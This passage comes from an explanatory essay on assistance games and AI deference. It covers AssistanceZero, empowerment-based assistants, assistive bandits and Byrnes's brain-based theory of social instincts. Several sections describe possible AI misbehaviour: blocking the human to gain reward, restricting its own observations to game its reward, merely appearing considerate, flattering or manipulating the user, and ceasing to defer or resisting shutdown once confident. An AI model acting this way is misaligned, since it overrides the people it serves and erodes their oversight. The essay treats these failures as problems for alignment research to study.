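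Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because it didn't know the house and got most of its early blocks wrong, and because its reward also depended on what the person did. After several adjustments, the best version built 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

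### Guessing the house and planning separately

Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess and Go. A neural network reads the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

- a first suggestion for the assistant's next action;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- the probability of each kind of block in each cell of the finished house;
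- the probability of each action the person might take next.

The third output is the assistant's belief about θ, represented as 1,100 cells with ten probabilities each. The fourth is its model of the human.

Before each action, the assistant searches through imagined continuations of the game. It picks a promising action of its own, draws the person's action from the fourth output, and works out from the rules what the grid would then look like. It scores the step by averaging over its belief:

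$$\hat{R}(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_{\theta} R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta\mid h')$$

Here *h* is the history and *h′* is the history with the two new actions added. If the assistant gives a block a 70% chance of being right, placing it scores 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates the remaining reward, and the search uses that estimate to update the value of every action that led there.

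The assistant trains by playing many games with a simulated person. The first output is trained to match the actions the search preferred, the second the rewards the pair received, the third the real blueprint, and the fourth what the simulated person did.

On houses the assistant had never seen, the simulated person working alone finished 71% of the building with 200 block actions. With the assistant's help, the pair finished 80%, the person needed only 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the network's first suggestions already reflected what it had learned from the search. A version without memory built nothing useful, because the assistant has to remember the person's actions to work out what she wants.

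### Which simulated person to train with

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two choose actions for reward, and one of them approximates the Boltzmann model. Three imitate recordings of five volunteers, who built houses in 18 games, nine alone and nine with help from an experienced player. The last three use a method called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but stays close to what the imitation model would do. The table shows the two reward-based models, the best imitation model, the piKL model built on it, and real people.

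| Human model | Cross entropy with the actions of people building alone (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, close to Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-based, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 80% | 95% |

Cross entropy measures how poorly a model predicts. With natural logarithms, 1.89 means that the model typically gave about a 15% probability to the action a person actually took, compared with about five in a million for the Boltzmann-like model. This is a problem for the theory in earlier sections, which relies heavily on the Boltzmann formula. Even in a simple game with a known goal, people often do things that the formula treats as almost impossible.

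The imitation model predicts the next action best but builds too slowly, because its small errors add up and lead it into situations that no volunteer reached. The piKL model predicts slightly less accurately but builds about as fast as real people.

The choice of human model also affected the assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. The median simulated person needed 241 block actions alone, 227 with the assistant trained on the Boltzmann-like model, and between 176 and 182 with the three trained on piKL models. They also found that a model with memory predicts people better than one that looks only at the current state, possibly because memory lets it infer how skilled a particular player is.

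### Tests with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in the way companies train language models. The first learned to predict the next human action from 10,000 simulated games without seeing the blueprint. It acted only when it was confident, much like a program that completes code as a programmer types. The second was the first assistant trained further to imitate an expert human helper. With the piKL person, these two built between 2% and 3% of the house and saved the person about five actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero built 26% and saved 66. The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human ratings because it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

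Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying orders. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated each for helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several praised how it responded to corrections. For example, if it built a wall one block too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

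The study is small, but it is evidence against the old complaint that assistance games only work for toy problems. Using a learned human model, the assistant helped strangers build houses it had never seen.

### What the experimenters had already supplied

The assistant learned to update its belief and to predict the person. The designers defined a goal as a grid of blocks, chose the collection of houses used as the prior, and set the reward at plus or minus 1 per block. They also showed the network the real blueprint afterward, thousands of times, so it could learn to guess it.

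The human model also depended on knowing what each volunteer wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any wish can fit any behaviour, but Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each volunteer the blueprint. The model only had to learn how people pursue a known goal. The programmers of the woman's robot can't assign her feelings about her letters and then record what she does.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models. Written descriptions of tasks would replace blueprints, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task had been done. This would make the set of goals much richer. Designers would still have to collect the descriptions, and the judge would have to understand each description the same way the user did.

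### Learning each other's signals

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of coming close to the best possible pair of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a simpler game that lasts *T* rounds. In each round the person has a preference θ, which can change from round to round, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

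"Assistance regret" measures what the pair loses by having to learn. It compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a version that asks for only a fraction α of the best total:

$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{t},\pi_A^{t};\theta_t)$$

For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, they give efficient algorithms for both players whose regret grows roughly as *T*<sup>3/4</sup>. This is slower than *T*, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code in which a string of human actions specifies the assistant's policy, regret grows roughly as √*T* and halving the average shortfall takes only four times as many rounds.

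The 63% limit arises because the best pair of policies is hard to find. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are more than 30 billion pairs. The search is easier if the assistant's response to each human action is chosen first, because the person can then pick the action that leads to the result she likes best. That leaves a table of the assistant's responses to fill in. Each new entry adds less when the table already contains good ones, and efficient methods for problems with such diminishing returns always reach at least 63% of the best value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst case, and many particular games will be easier.

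The assistant needs to know only its own list of actions and the reward it gets each time. The person has to know her preference and the whole reward function. She must also run an algorithm that plans for both players and rarely changes its plan, so that the assistant has time to adapt. The guarantee applies when both players follow their algorithms, which a real person is unlikely to do.

The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which the robot in a standard assistance game never does. For a brain-like agent, this would require a reward button that always reported exactly how satisfied she is, which the programmers don't have. Her preferences must also not depend on what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there are basic limits on learning when preferences do depend on the assistant's actions, as hers would if the robot's tidying reminded her of the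 letters.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The human in a standard assistance game knows θ from the start, but a real person may not know how much her letters matter until she reads one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of a person who is still learning her own preferences. She faces several options, each with an unknown average reward. In each round she suggests one, the robot carries out that option or another, and she experiences the resulting reward. The robot sees her suggestions but never the rewards.

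If the human already knows what she likes and suggests the best option more often than any other, the robot can carry out her most frequent suggestion. This rule can fail while she is still learning. If a good option disappoints her the first time, she may stop suggesting it. The robot then keeps choosing the option she suggests most, so she never tries the good one again. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability in some games. A better robot has her try every option occasionally, and less often over time.

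Some people who choose badly alone are easy to help. For example, someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one will keep going back to poor options forever. But when she suggests options to a robot, it can always tell from her next suggestion whether the last result was good, so it can choose as well as if it had observed the rewards itself.

Chan and colleagues tested this in simulation with four options, fifty rounds and rewards of 0 or 1. A robot that knew the switching habit raised the person's total reward by 3.75, while one that assumed she already knew what she wanted lowered it by 1.97. For someone who usually picks whatever has worked best so far, a robot that knew this habit raised the total by 2.13, and one that made the wrong assumption lowered it by 3.95. Four of the five kinds of learner did worse with a robot that assumed they knew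 what they wanted than with no help. A robot with the wrong model of how the person learned could also do harm, but a robot trained on one common learning rule helped all the less capable learners.

Lawrence Chan revisited this work about seven years later in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan still thinks that people often have to experience things to find out what they want, and that robots should allow for it. But Chan now considers the setting perhaps too simple to be interesting and finds it unclear how to use the idea in a practical algorithm, since the original paper trained a network on simulated learners and used no real human data. AssistanceZero also lacks data from real people discovering what they want, because its volunteers had a blueprint in front of them.

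### Keeping her options open

Other researchers don't try to find out what the person wants. They train the assistant to increase her influence on what happens next, which they call her empowerment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure it by mutual information, which is how much her present action tells an observer about the future:

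$$I(a^H;\,s^+\mid s)$$

Here *s* is the present state and *s*<sup>+</sup> is a later one. Suppose the woman is equally likely to open the box or leave it alone, and the two choices lead to different later states. Her choice then carries one bit of information about *s*<sup>+</sup>. If the robot throws the box out, her choice carries none. So this robot keeps the letters without forming any view about whether she treasures them, and it would keep her old newspapers for the same reason.

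Myers and colleagues trained two networks to predict the future, one that received the person's action as input and one that didn't, and rewarded the assistant for the difference between their predictions. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen, with a simulated partner that imitates people. In one small kitchen, the partner scored 91 with this assistant, 69 with an assistant that moved at random, and 39 with one designed to infer the partner's reward. The new assistant also came first in two other kitchens, by smaller margins. They didn't test it with real people.

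The measure doesn't require a belief about θ, but it depends on the choices the person actually makes, so an option she never takes adds nothing to it. If she opens the box one day in a hundred, her choice each day carries at most 0.08 bits. If she leaves it closed for ten days, the robot may see nothing in the box to protect, which is the same mistake that a bad human model caused earlier.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, increasing empowerment raises a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states. These assumptions bring back a human model and a prior, in a form that fits no real person. Myers and colleagues also point out that a person's goal may limit her options. A couple who have a child can travel less, but an assistant should not discourage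 them from having one for that reason.

*Predictable code.* Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. If a language model can easily predict what the programmer will write next, writing it herself gives her little influence, so the assistant learns to complete the predictable part and stop where her next decision begins. For each program in the training data, Ellis and colleagues pick the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.

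Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they preferred the new one. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from making fewer and shorter suggestions. The new assistant made 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long.

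The language model serves as the model of the human here, and the better it predicts her, the less it leaves for her to do. If the assistant keeps writing only while its whole completion is at least 80% likely to be right, a model that assigns 99% probability to each successive word or symbol completes about 22 of them. At 99.9%, it completes about 220. A model that could predict her perfectly would write the whole program. This is convergence again, but on her next action instead of her wishes. By the same rule, a household robot that predicted with certainty that she would say yes would throw the box out without asking, to save her effort.

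*Every goal she might have.* Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that doesn't depend on what she usually does. The robot considers a wide range of goals that she might have, and estimates the probability *V* that she could reach each one if she wanted to. Her power, in bits, is

$$W=\log_2\sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

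where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than gambles. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. The robot never forms a belief about which goal she really has, so it has nothing to converge on. It gains by following her orders because an obedient robot lets her reach more goals. For several people, they combine the scores so that if one person loses her last choice between two things, no gain to any single other person who already has such a choice can make up for it.

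Suppose she has two possible goals, keeping the letters and getting rid of them. If the robot does as she says and she never slips, both probabilities are 1 and her power is one bit. If the robot always throws the letters out, one probability is 1 and the other is 0, so her power is zero bits. If she decides but presses the wrong button with probability ε, the sum is 2(1 − ε)². This falls below 1 when ε is more than about 29%, and the robot then rates her power as higher when it decides for her than when it lets her decide.

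In the off-switch game, the error rate that the robot tolerated was 7.1% at first and fell to almost zero as it learned what she wanted. Here the limit stays at 29% however well the robot knows her wishes. This is an improvement, and the deference comes from a different source. But the robot still needs a model of her abilities. Heitzig and Potham have it assume how rational she is, what her habits are and what she expects others to do. A robot that wrongly considered her confused would overrule her, and one that overestimated her might store the box in an attic she can't climb to. Heitzig and Potham work out what the objective implies in a range of model situations, but no person has lived with a robot that follows it.

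### Rewards from a learned network

An agent whose reward came from a trained readout might find situations that score well but lack what the labels described. None of the assistants in these experiments got its reward from a readout of a concept that a network had formed for other purposes, so the experiments don't show whether such a concept survives once an agent is trained to pursue it. Two of the assistants come close to parts of the design.

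AssistanceZero guesses the blueprint with a predictor trained on labels and attached to a network's internal activity, and its search looks for actions that score well under that predictor. The predictor held up in easy conditions. The labels were always correct and kept coming throughout training, and no action the assistant could take would change the blueprint or hide it from the trainer. Even with correct labels, continued training tended to make the predictor adapt too much to the most recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty that kept new guesses close to old ones. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlap.

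Myers and colleagues' assistant learns from a reward computed by a network that is itself changing, and this was stable enough to be useful in small games. Its networks needed no labels because the designers could define influence with a formula, but nobody can write a formula for what a person wants. A robot in a real house could restrict its own observations by looking away, and Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to do this might raise its reward without helping anyone.

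### Letting her choose when the assistant is sure

Each of these assistants worked in a single small world, where the designers had either fixed the form of the goals or included no goals. A household robot would have to work out for itself that a person can have feelings about letters. The games are also poor tests of deference. In the Minecraft game, placing a wrong block loses one point and breaking it earns the point back, so an assistant that is slightly more than half sure may as well try. A robot that throws out a box of letters can't undo the mistake that way. The Minecraft assistant also cannot ask questions, and the person cannot switch it off.

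One variant of the bandit experiment gives the robot a choice like the one in the off-switch game. In each round, the robot either picks an option itself or lets the person pick, and it learns about her only when she picks. Chan and colleagues trained the robot on fifty-round games and found that it behaved in three stages. It first picked options at random so that she could discover what she liked. Then it let her choose and watched. Finally, it picked what it estimated was her favourite in every remaining round.

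The robot did this because it had nothing more to learn from her, her occasional slips would have lowered the total, and the designers had given it no other reason to let her choose. She had no way to object. None of these researchers has given the person an off switch, let a capable assistant study her until its estimates settled, and then recorded what it did when she reached for the switch.

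## What human and animal brains show about caring what others want

The woman with the letters has a sister who has known her all her life and is sure the woman would be happier without them. The sister could throw the box away, but she leaves it on the shelf. People often defer to each other like this, whereas the robots in the off-switch games stop deferring once they are that sure.

The human brain is also the only known system that learns its own model of the world and comes to care, at least sometimes, about what other people want. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch, evolution had the same problem as the programmers, because neither genes nor code can refer directly to a concept that has yet to be learned. How brains solve this might show how to build a robot that cares what the woman wants, and whether it would keep deferring to her.

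### A crude detector that trains a better one

Imprinting in young birds is a simple case. A gosling follows its mother soon after hatching, but it can't hatch knowing what she looks like. If she is missing, it may follow another animal, a boot or a box. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes suggests how a brain could produce this behaviour:

1. A fixed visual circuit reacts to anything that looks roughly like a mother.
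2. From about 13 to 16 hours after hatching, each reaction acts as a label for a small predictor, which learns to fire at whatever the gosling is seeing.
3. The learning then stops for good.
4. The genes fix where the predictor sends its output, so an innate circuit can reward the gosling for staying close to whatever makes the predictor fire.

The predictor is a readout whose labels come from the crude circuit instead of from people labeling videos. Byrnes offers this as practice in thinking about such circuits and says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

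Experiments on chicks support the idea of a crude inborn detector. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues at Cambridge hatched chicks in the dark and later let them choose between a stuffed hen and other objects. Chicks that had never seen a hen still came to prefer it. Jumbling the hen's parts made it less attractive unless the head and neck stayed intact. The chicks found a stuffed animal of another species about as attractive as the hen. Learning to recognise a particular object is a separate process, since damage to one region of the forebrain impaired it but didn't affect the inborn preference.

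Other results fit Byrnes's version less well. Chicks that first got used to a coloured box became more attracted to the hen over the following day, so the inborn preference still mattered after the first learning. Johnson and Horn thought that this preference mainly makes chicks look at hens, and that the forebrain then learns from whatever they look at. On this view, the innate circuit influences what the forebrain learns from but doesn't supply labels. A programmer could copy either arrangement, but supplying labels gives more control over what the predictor learns.

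A detector that reacts only to what is in view would also be easy to fool. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes a person whose innate circuits punish the sight of a big spider. If nothing else happened, she would soon learn to shut her eyes. He thinks people stay anxious with their eyes shut because the predictor's output feeds back into those circuits, which then react to the thought of a spider much as they do to a real one. This is how a belief can produce reward, so the sister would feel bad about a box she knew to be empty, even if it was taped shut and the woman was smiling.

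### From a face to another person's feelings

Byrnes applies the same idea to people in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose the sister looks up and sees the woman crying over a letter. On his account, the following happens within a fraction of a second:

1. Crude detectors for faces, voices, movement and touch switch on a signal that means "I am thinking of a person". A learned predictor can also switch it on when nobody is there.
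2. The signal pulls the sister's attention to the woman and briefly away from the sensations of her own body.
3. The part of her world model that represents feelings normally has to match her own body. Now it settles on whatever feeling she associates with the woman, which is grief.
4. Another predictor has learned, from the sister's own life, that grief goes with displeasure. It learned this only while she was attending to her own body, but it still responds now.
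5. An innate circuit receives "person" and "displeasure" together and can react to the combination as somebody else's unhappiness.

The innate circuit needs no concept of the woman, the letters or grief. It also doesn't need concepts to form in a fixed place in the brain. Simpler theories do, so they have trouble explaining the case of people blind from birth. A voice or a touch can train the predictor as well as a face can.

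Two more quantities decide what the circuit does with the other person's feelings. One is whether the sister regards her as a friend or an enemy, and the other is the sister's momentary arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A rough formula is

$$\text{reward} \approx f \times a \times p$$

where *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *a* is arousal, and *p* is how pleased or displeased the other person seems. If *f* is 1, *a* is 0.5 and *p* is −0.8, the sister gets a reward of −0.4 and wants to comfort the woman. For an enemy with *f* = −1 the reward would be 0.4, which is spite. For someone who matters twice as much to her, such as her boss, it would be −0.8.

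This circuit reacts only to feelings. Byrnes notes that innate circuits can't use the fact that someone is looking at a saxophone, because they don't encode what a saxophone is. So in his theory, people get an innate reward when another person seems to feel good, not when she gets what she wants, and any respect for her wishes has to develop from that reward.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks respect for wishes comes from the same circuit, because of when it fires. One trigger is eye contact. When the woman looks at her sister, she is usually thinking about her sister, so whatever she seems to feel then is probably about her sister. The sister's brain gets a reward if the woman looks pleased and a penalty if she looks hurt. After enough of these moments, the sister wants the woman to think well of her, as well as to be happy.

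In 2025 Byrnes divided the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want her to be happy | Approval Reward: I want her to like me and what I do |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want her to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Approval Reward may explain how people avoid the first-person problem, in which a robot that learns from videos can't tell "I am asking her" from "somebody is asking somebody". When the woman frowns at her sister, the sister receives the penalty while thinking about her own conduct. Videos can't provide such a penalty, and Byrnes accepts in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an AI would need to talk to live people who judge it. Those people would judge only what they noticed,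 so the AI could still learn merely to appear considerate.

### How much of this is established

Byrnes considers the crude detectors and learned predictors solid, and feels fairly good about the brief switch of attention. He calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of the theory, is still a preprint. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

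The essay describes published research that supports the general picture. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which makes sense if evolution put most of its specific instructions there. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and leads mice to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different group of hypothalamic neurons that controls mating by combining the animal's internal drive with social contact.

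These results show that the hypothalamus shapes what mice want from each other, but not that any circuit there responds to what another mouse feels. Byrnes thinks loneliness has a separate circuit from compassion, and as far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. He suggests looking for the "person" signal by finding a face detector in the brainstem, tracing its outputs, and studying the targets one by one.

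Songbirds provide better evidence that reward can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes to the memorised one. These error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. The genes can't contain the older bird's song, so the reward must depend on a memory. But the bird can compare its own voice directly with the song it remembers, and nobody can compare another's wishes with anything that directly.

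Rats help each other in ways that look deliberate. Byrnes cites a 2015 study by Márquez and colleagues, in which rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, and a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they were on friendly terms with it. He doesn't think either result requires his circuit, because rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

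USC Dornsife reports a study in *Psychological Science* in which participants came to care more about a person after that person's happiness had been linked to rewards for the participants, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that people start to see someone as a friend when good things happen around that person. But the participants already had a lifetime of social experience and whatever instincts people are born with, so the study doesn't show that the same training would make a robot care about anyone.

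The theory is also hard to test by watching behaviour. One reader of *Social drives 1* raised awkward cases, such as envy of a friend's success and compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes answered that people can switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two, depending on what they attend to. The reader proposed experiments on facial muscles and stage fright, but Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result, because nobody knows what a participant is thinking. That is a fair objection to the experiments, but it also means that everyday examples, including his own, support the theory only weakly.

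### Deferring to a friend who is wrong

In the off-switch game, the robot's reason to wait for the woman fell from 0.083 to less than two millionths as the robot grew surer about the letters. Her sister's reason not to throw them out doesn't seem to shrink like this. Suppose the sister's sympathy gives her half a unit of reward for each unit of good she expects to do, and the woman's anger would take away 0.8. If throwing the box out is worth 1 to the woman, her sister gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so she leaves it alone. Her reward stays at −0.3 even as she becomes surer that throwing it out is worth 1.

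A larger benefit would change the answer. If the action were worth 10, the sister would get 4.2 and go ahead. Similarly, people let a friend take a job they think is a mistake, but they grab her arm if she is about to step in front of a bus.

The robot discussed earlier could have a similar reason to obey if it learned that the woman minded being overruled. The sister's reason is more dependable because it is part of her own motivation. She could misjudge how much the woman minds and still dislike imagining the woman's face when she finds the shelf empty.

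Approval could also explain why people defer when nobody is watching. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes contrasts people with a robot whose reward button someone secretly presses whenever it follows the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want people to notice when it follows the rules. A person's reward circuits respond to her own thoughts, so imagining how she would look to people she admires produces a little reward or penalty. He thinks this happens thousands of times a day, and over the years it turns into pride in being a certain kind of person. The sister might then leave the letters alone because she doesn't want to be someone who goes behind the woman's back.

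Byrnes also traces the ordinary human idea of helpfulness to Approval Reward. Christiano once wrote that normal people would change tactics if the people they were trying to help really disliked the help. Byrnes agrees, but says Approval Reward is the reason they would, and that an AI without anything like it would have no such inclination.

Uncertainty may still play a part. People who say they are sure are often wrong, and sensible people know this about themselves. A norm such as "don't throw out other people's things" may also reflect the mistakes of many confident people, so someone who follows it benefits from their experience without feeling any doubt. It is hard to explain where norms come from by approval alone. Another reader pointed out that punishing a rule-breaker wins approval only if people already see such punishment as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that people first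 get angry at those who make their lives worse, and that others then learn to read anger as a sign of what somebody values.

The two explanations differ about whom people should defer to. If uncertainty were the whole reason, people would defer most to those who know their own wishes best. If approval matters, they will defer most to those whose opinion feels important. Many people give way to a boss who is plainly mistaken, yet make decisions for a frail parent who knows exactly what she wants, so approval is probably a large part of the explanation. A robot with human instincts might therefore defer to the woman with the letters only as long as she seemed important.

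### How human deference fails

Sympathy without a desire for approval leads to paternalism. Byrnes says sympathy gives people some motivation to put unhappy people into pleasant simulations against their will, or to slip antidepressants into their drinks. He thinks the desire for approval usually wins, so most people don't want to do such things. But it depends whose approval is at stake, and the approval of colleagues can outweigh a patient's objections. Doctors performed lobotomies on patients who had not agreed to them, and Egas Moniz, who introduced the operation, won a Nobel Prize for it in 1949.

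Wanting approval also makes manipulation attractive. If the sister throws out the box openly, she loses 0.8 for the woman's anger. If she talks the woman into it on a bad day, she gets the 0.5 for helping and may get some gratitude too. So a person who cares about both the woman's happiness and her good opinion has a reason to try to change what she wants. The same desire for approval leads people to flatter, soften bad news and hide their mistakes. The sister can be manipulated too, since someone who knows that the sister cares about her can use tears to get her way.

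People can also stop the circuit from responding at all, and Byrnes lists five ways this happens. They may not think about the other person, may think of her without really seeing a person, may see her as an enemy, may see her as unimportant, or may wrongly believe that she is fine. All five can happen by accident, but people also have a motive to bring them about, because another person's suffering is unpleasant. The easiest way is to look away. Slave owners, for example, had a motive to believe that their slaves were content. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues, in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, review research showing that hostile emotions can lead people to dehumanise other groups. This fits the idea that seeing someone as an enemy changes the response to her pain.

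Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever keep looking at a suffering friend. He suggests that they like to think of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety pulls their attention back, and that love and a general interest in people also help. A robot with only the sympathy circuit would lack all of these, so it might learn to stay out of the room when the woman was reading her letters.

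### Where the comparison with a robot breaks down

The sister recognises grief because she has felt it. Her predictor learned from her own body, but a robot without grief would have nothing similar to learn from. Byrnes considers giving an AI human-like emotions, or having programmers find and label the emotion concepts it forms by watching people. He leans towards labelling, which has the same problems as a trained readout. Programmers could remove spite by fixing *f* above zero, but Byrnes worries that an agent that never feels an emotion may not recognise it in others.

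A robot might also think much faster than people. If it ran a hundred times faster, one conversation a day would be like one every hundred days for a person. Human social instincts work in people who meet others constantly and see their reactions during conversation. People who lose that contact for long periods often behave strangely, and a fast robot would spend most of its time without it.

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes says that his biggest concern about copying human instincts may be that they might have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society, with a rough balance of power, and for as long as the agent exists. The sister can't take over the woman's house without relatives, neighbours and eventually the police getting involved. A much more capable robot would have less to fear from any of them.

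Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether decent behaviour depends on a small chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines somebody finding out, and an agent that could rule this out might feel no restraint. But he also worries about being caught by people who wouldn't mind, and he readily disagrees with people in public when he knows it will annoy them. He concludes that he really cares about being honest. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can gain by brainwashing an imaginary admirer. He now thinks that some of these motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. However, people with unchecked power over others often behave badly.

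People also differ widely. Byrnes imagines someone who hardly reacts to a stranger's voice across a room but reacts strongly when somebody looks at her. She will care a lot about being admired and much less about how others feel. Some people seem to have little compassion or concern for approval. Byrnes suspects that their arousal is unusually low, which would weaken every reward from the circuit but not affect hunger and other drives. If *a* in the formula is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the woman's tears lower such a person's reward by 0.04 instead of 0.4, and that person might throw out the letters just to get the shelf.

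Human brains show that a learned world model and a fixed set of innate rewards can produce someone like the sister, and that small differences in the same design can produce someone very unlike her. Programmers who copied this design would have to choose its settings. Byrnes plans to look for them in personality research, by working out how differences in the strength of innate drives lead to different kinds of adults.
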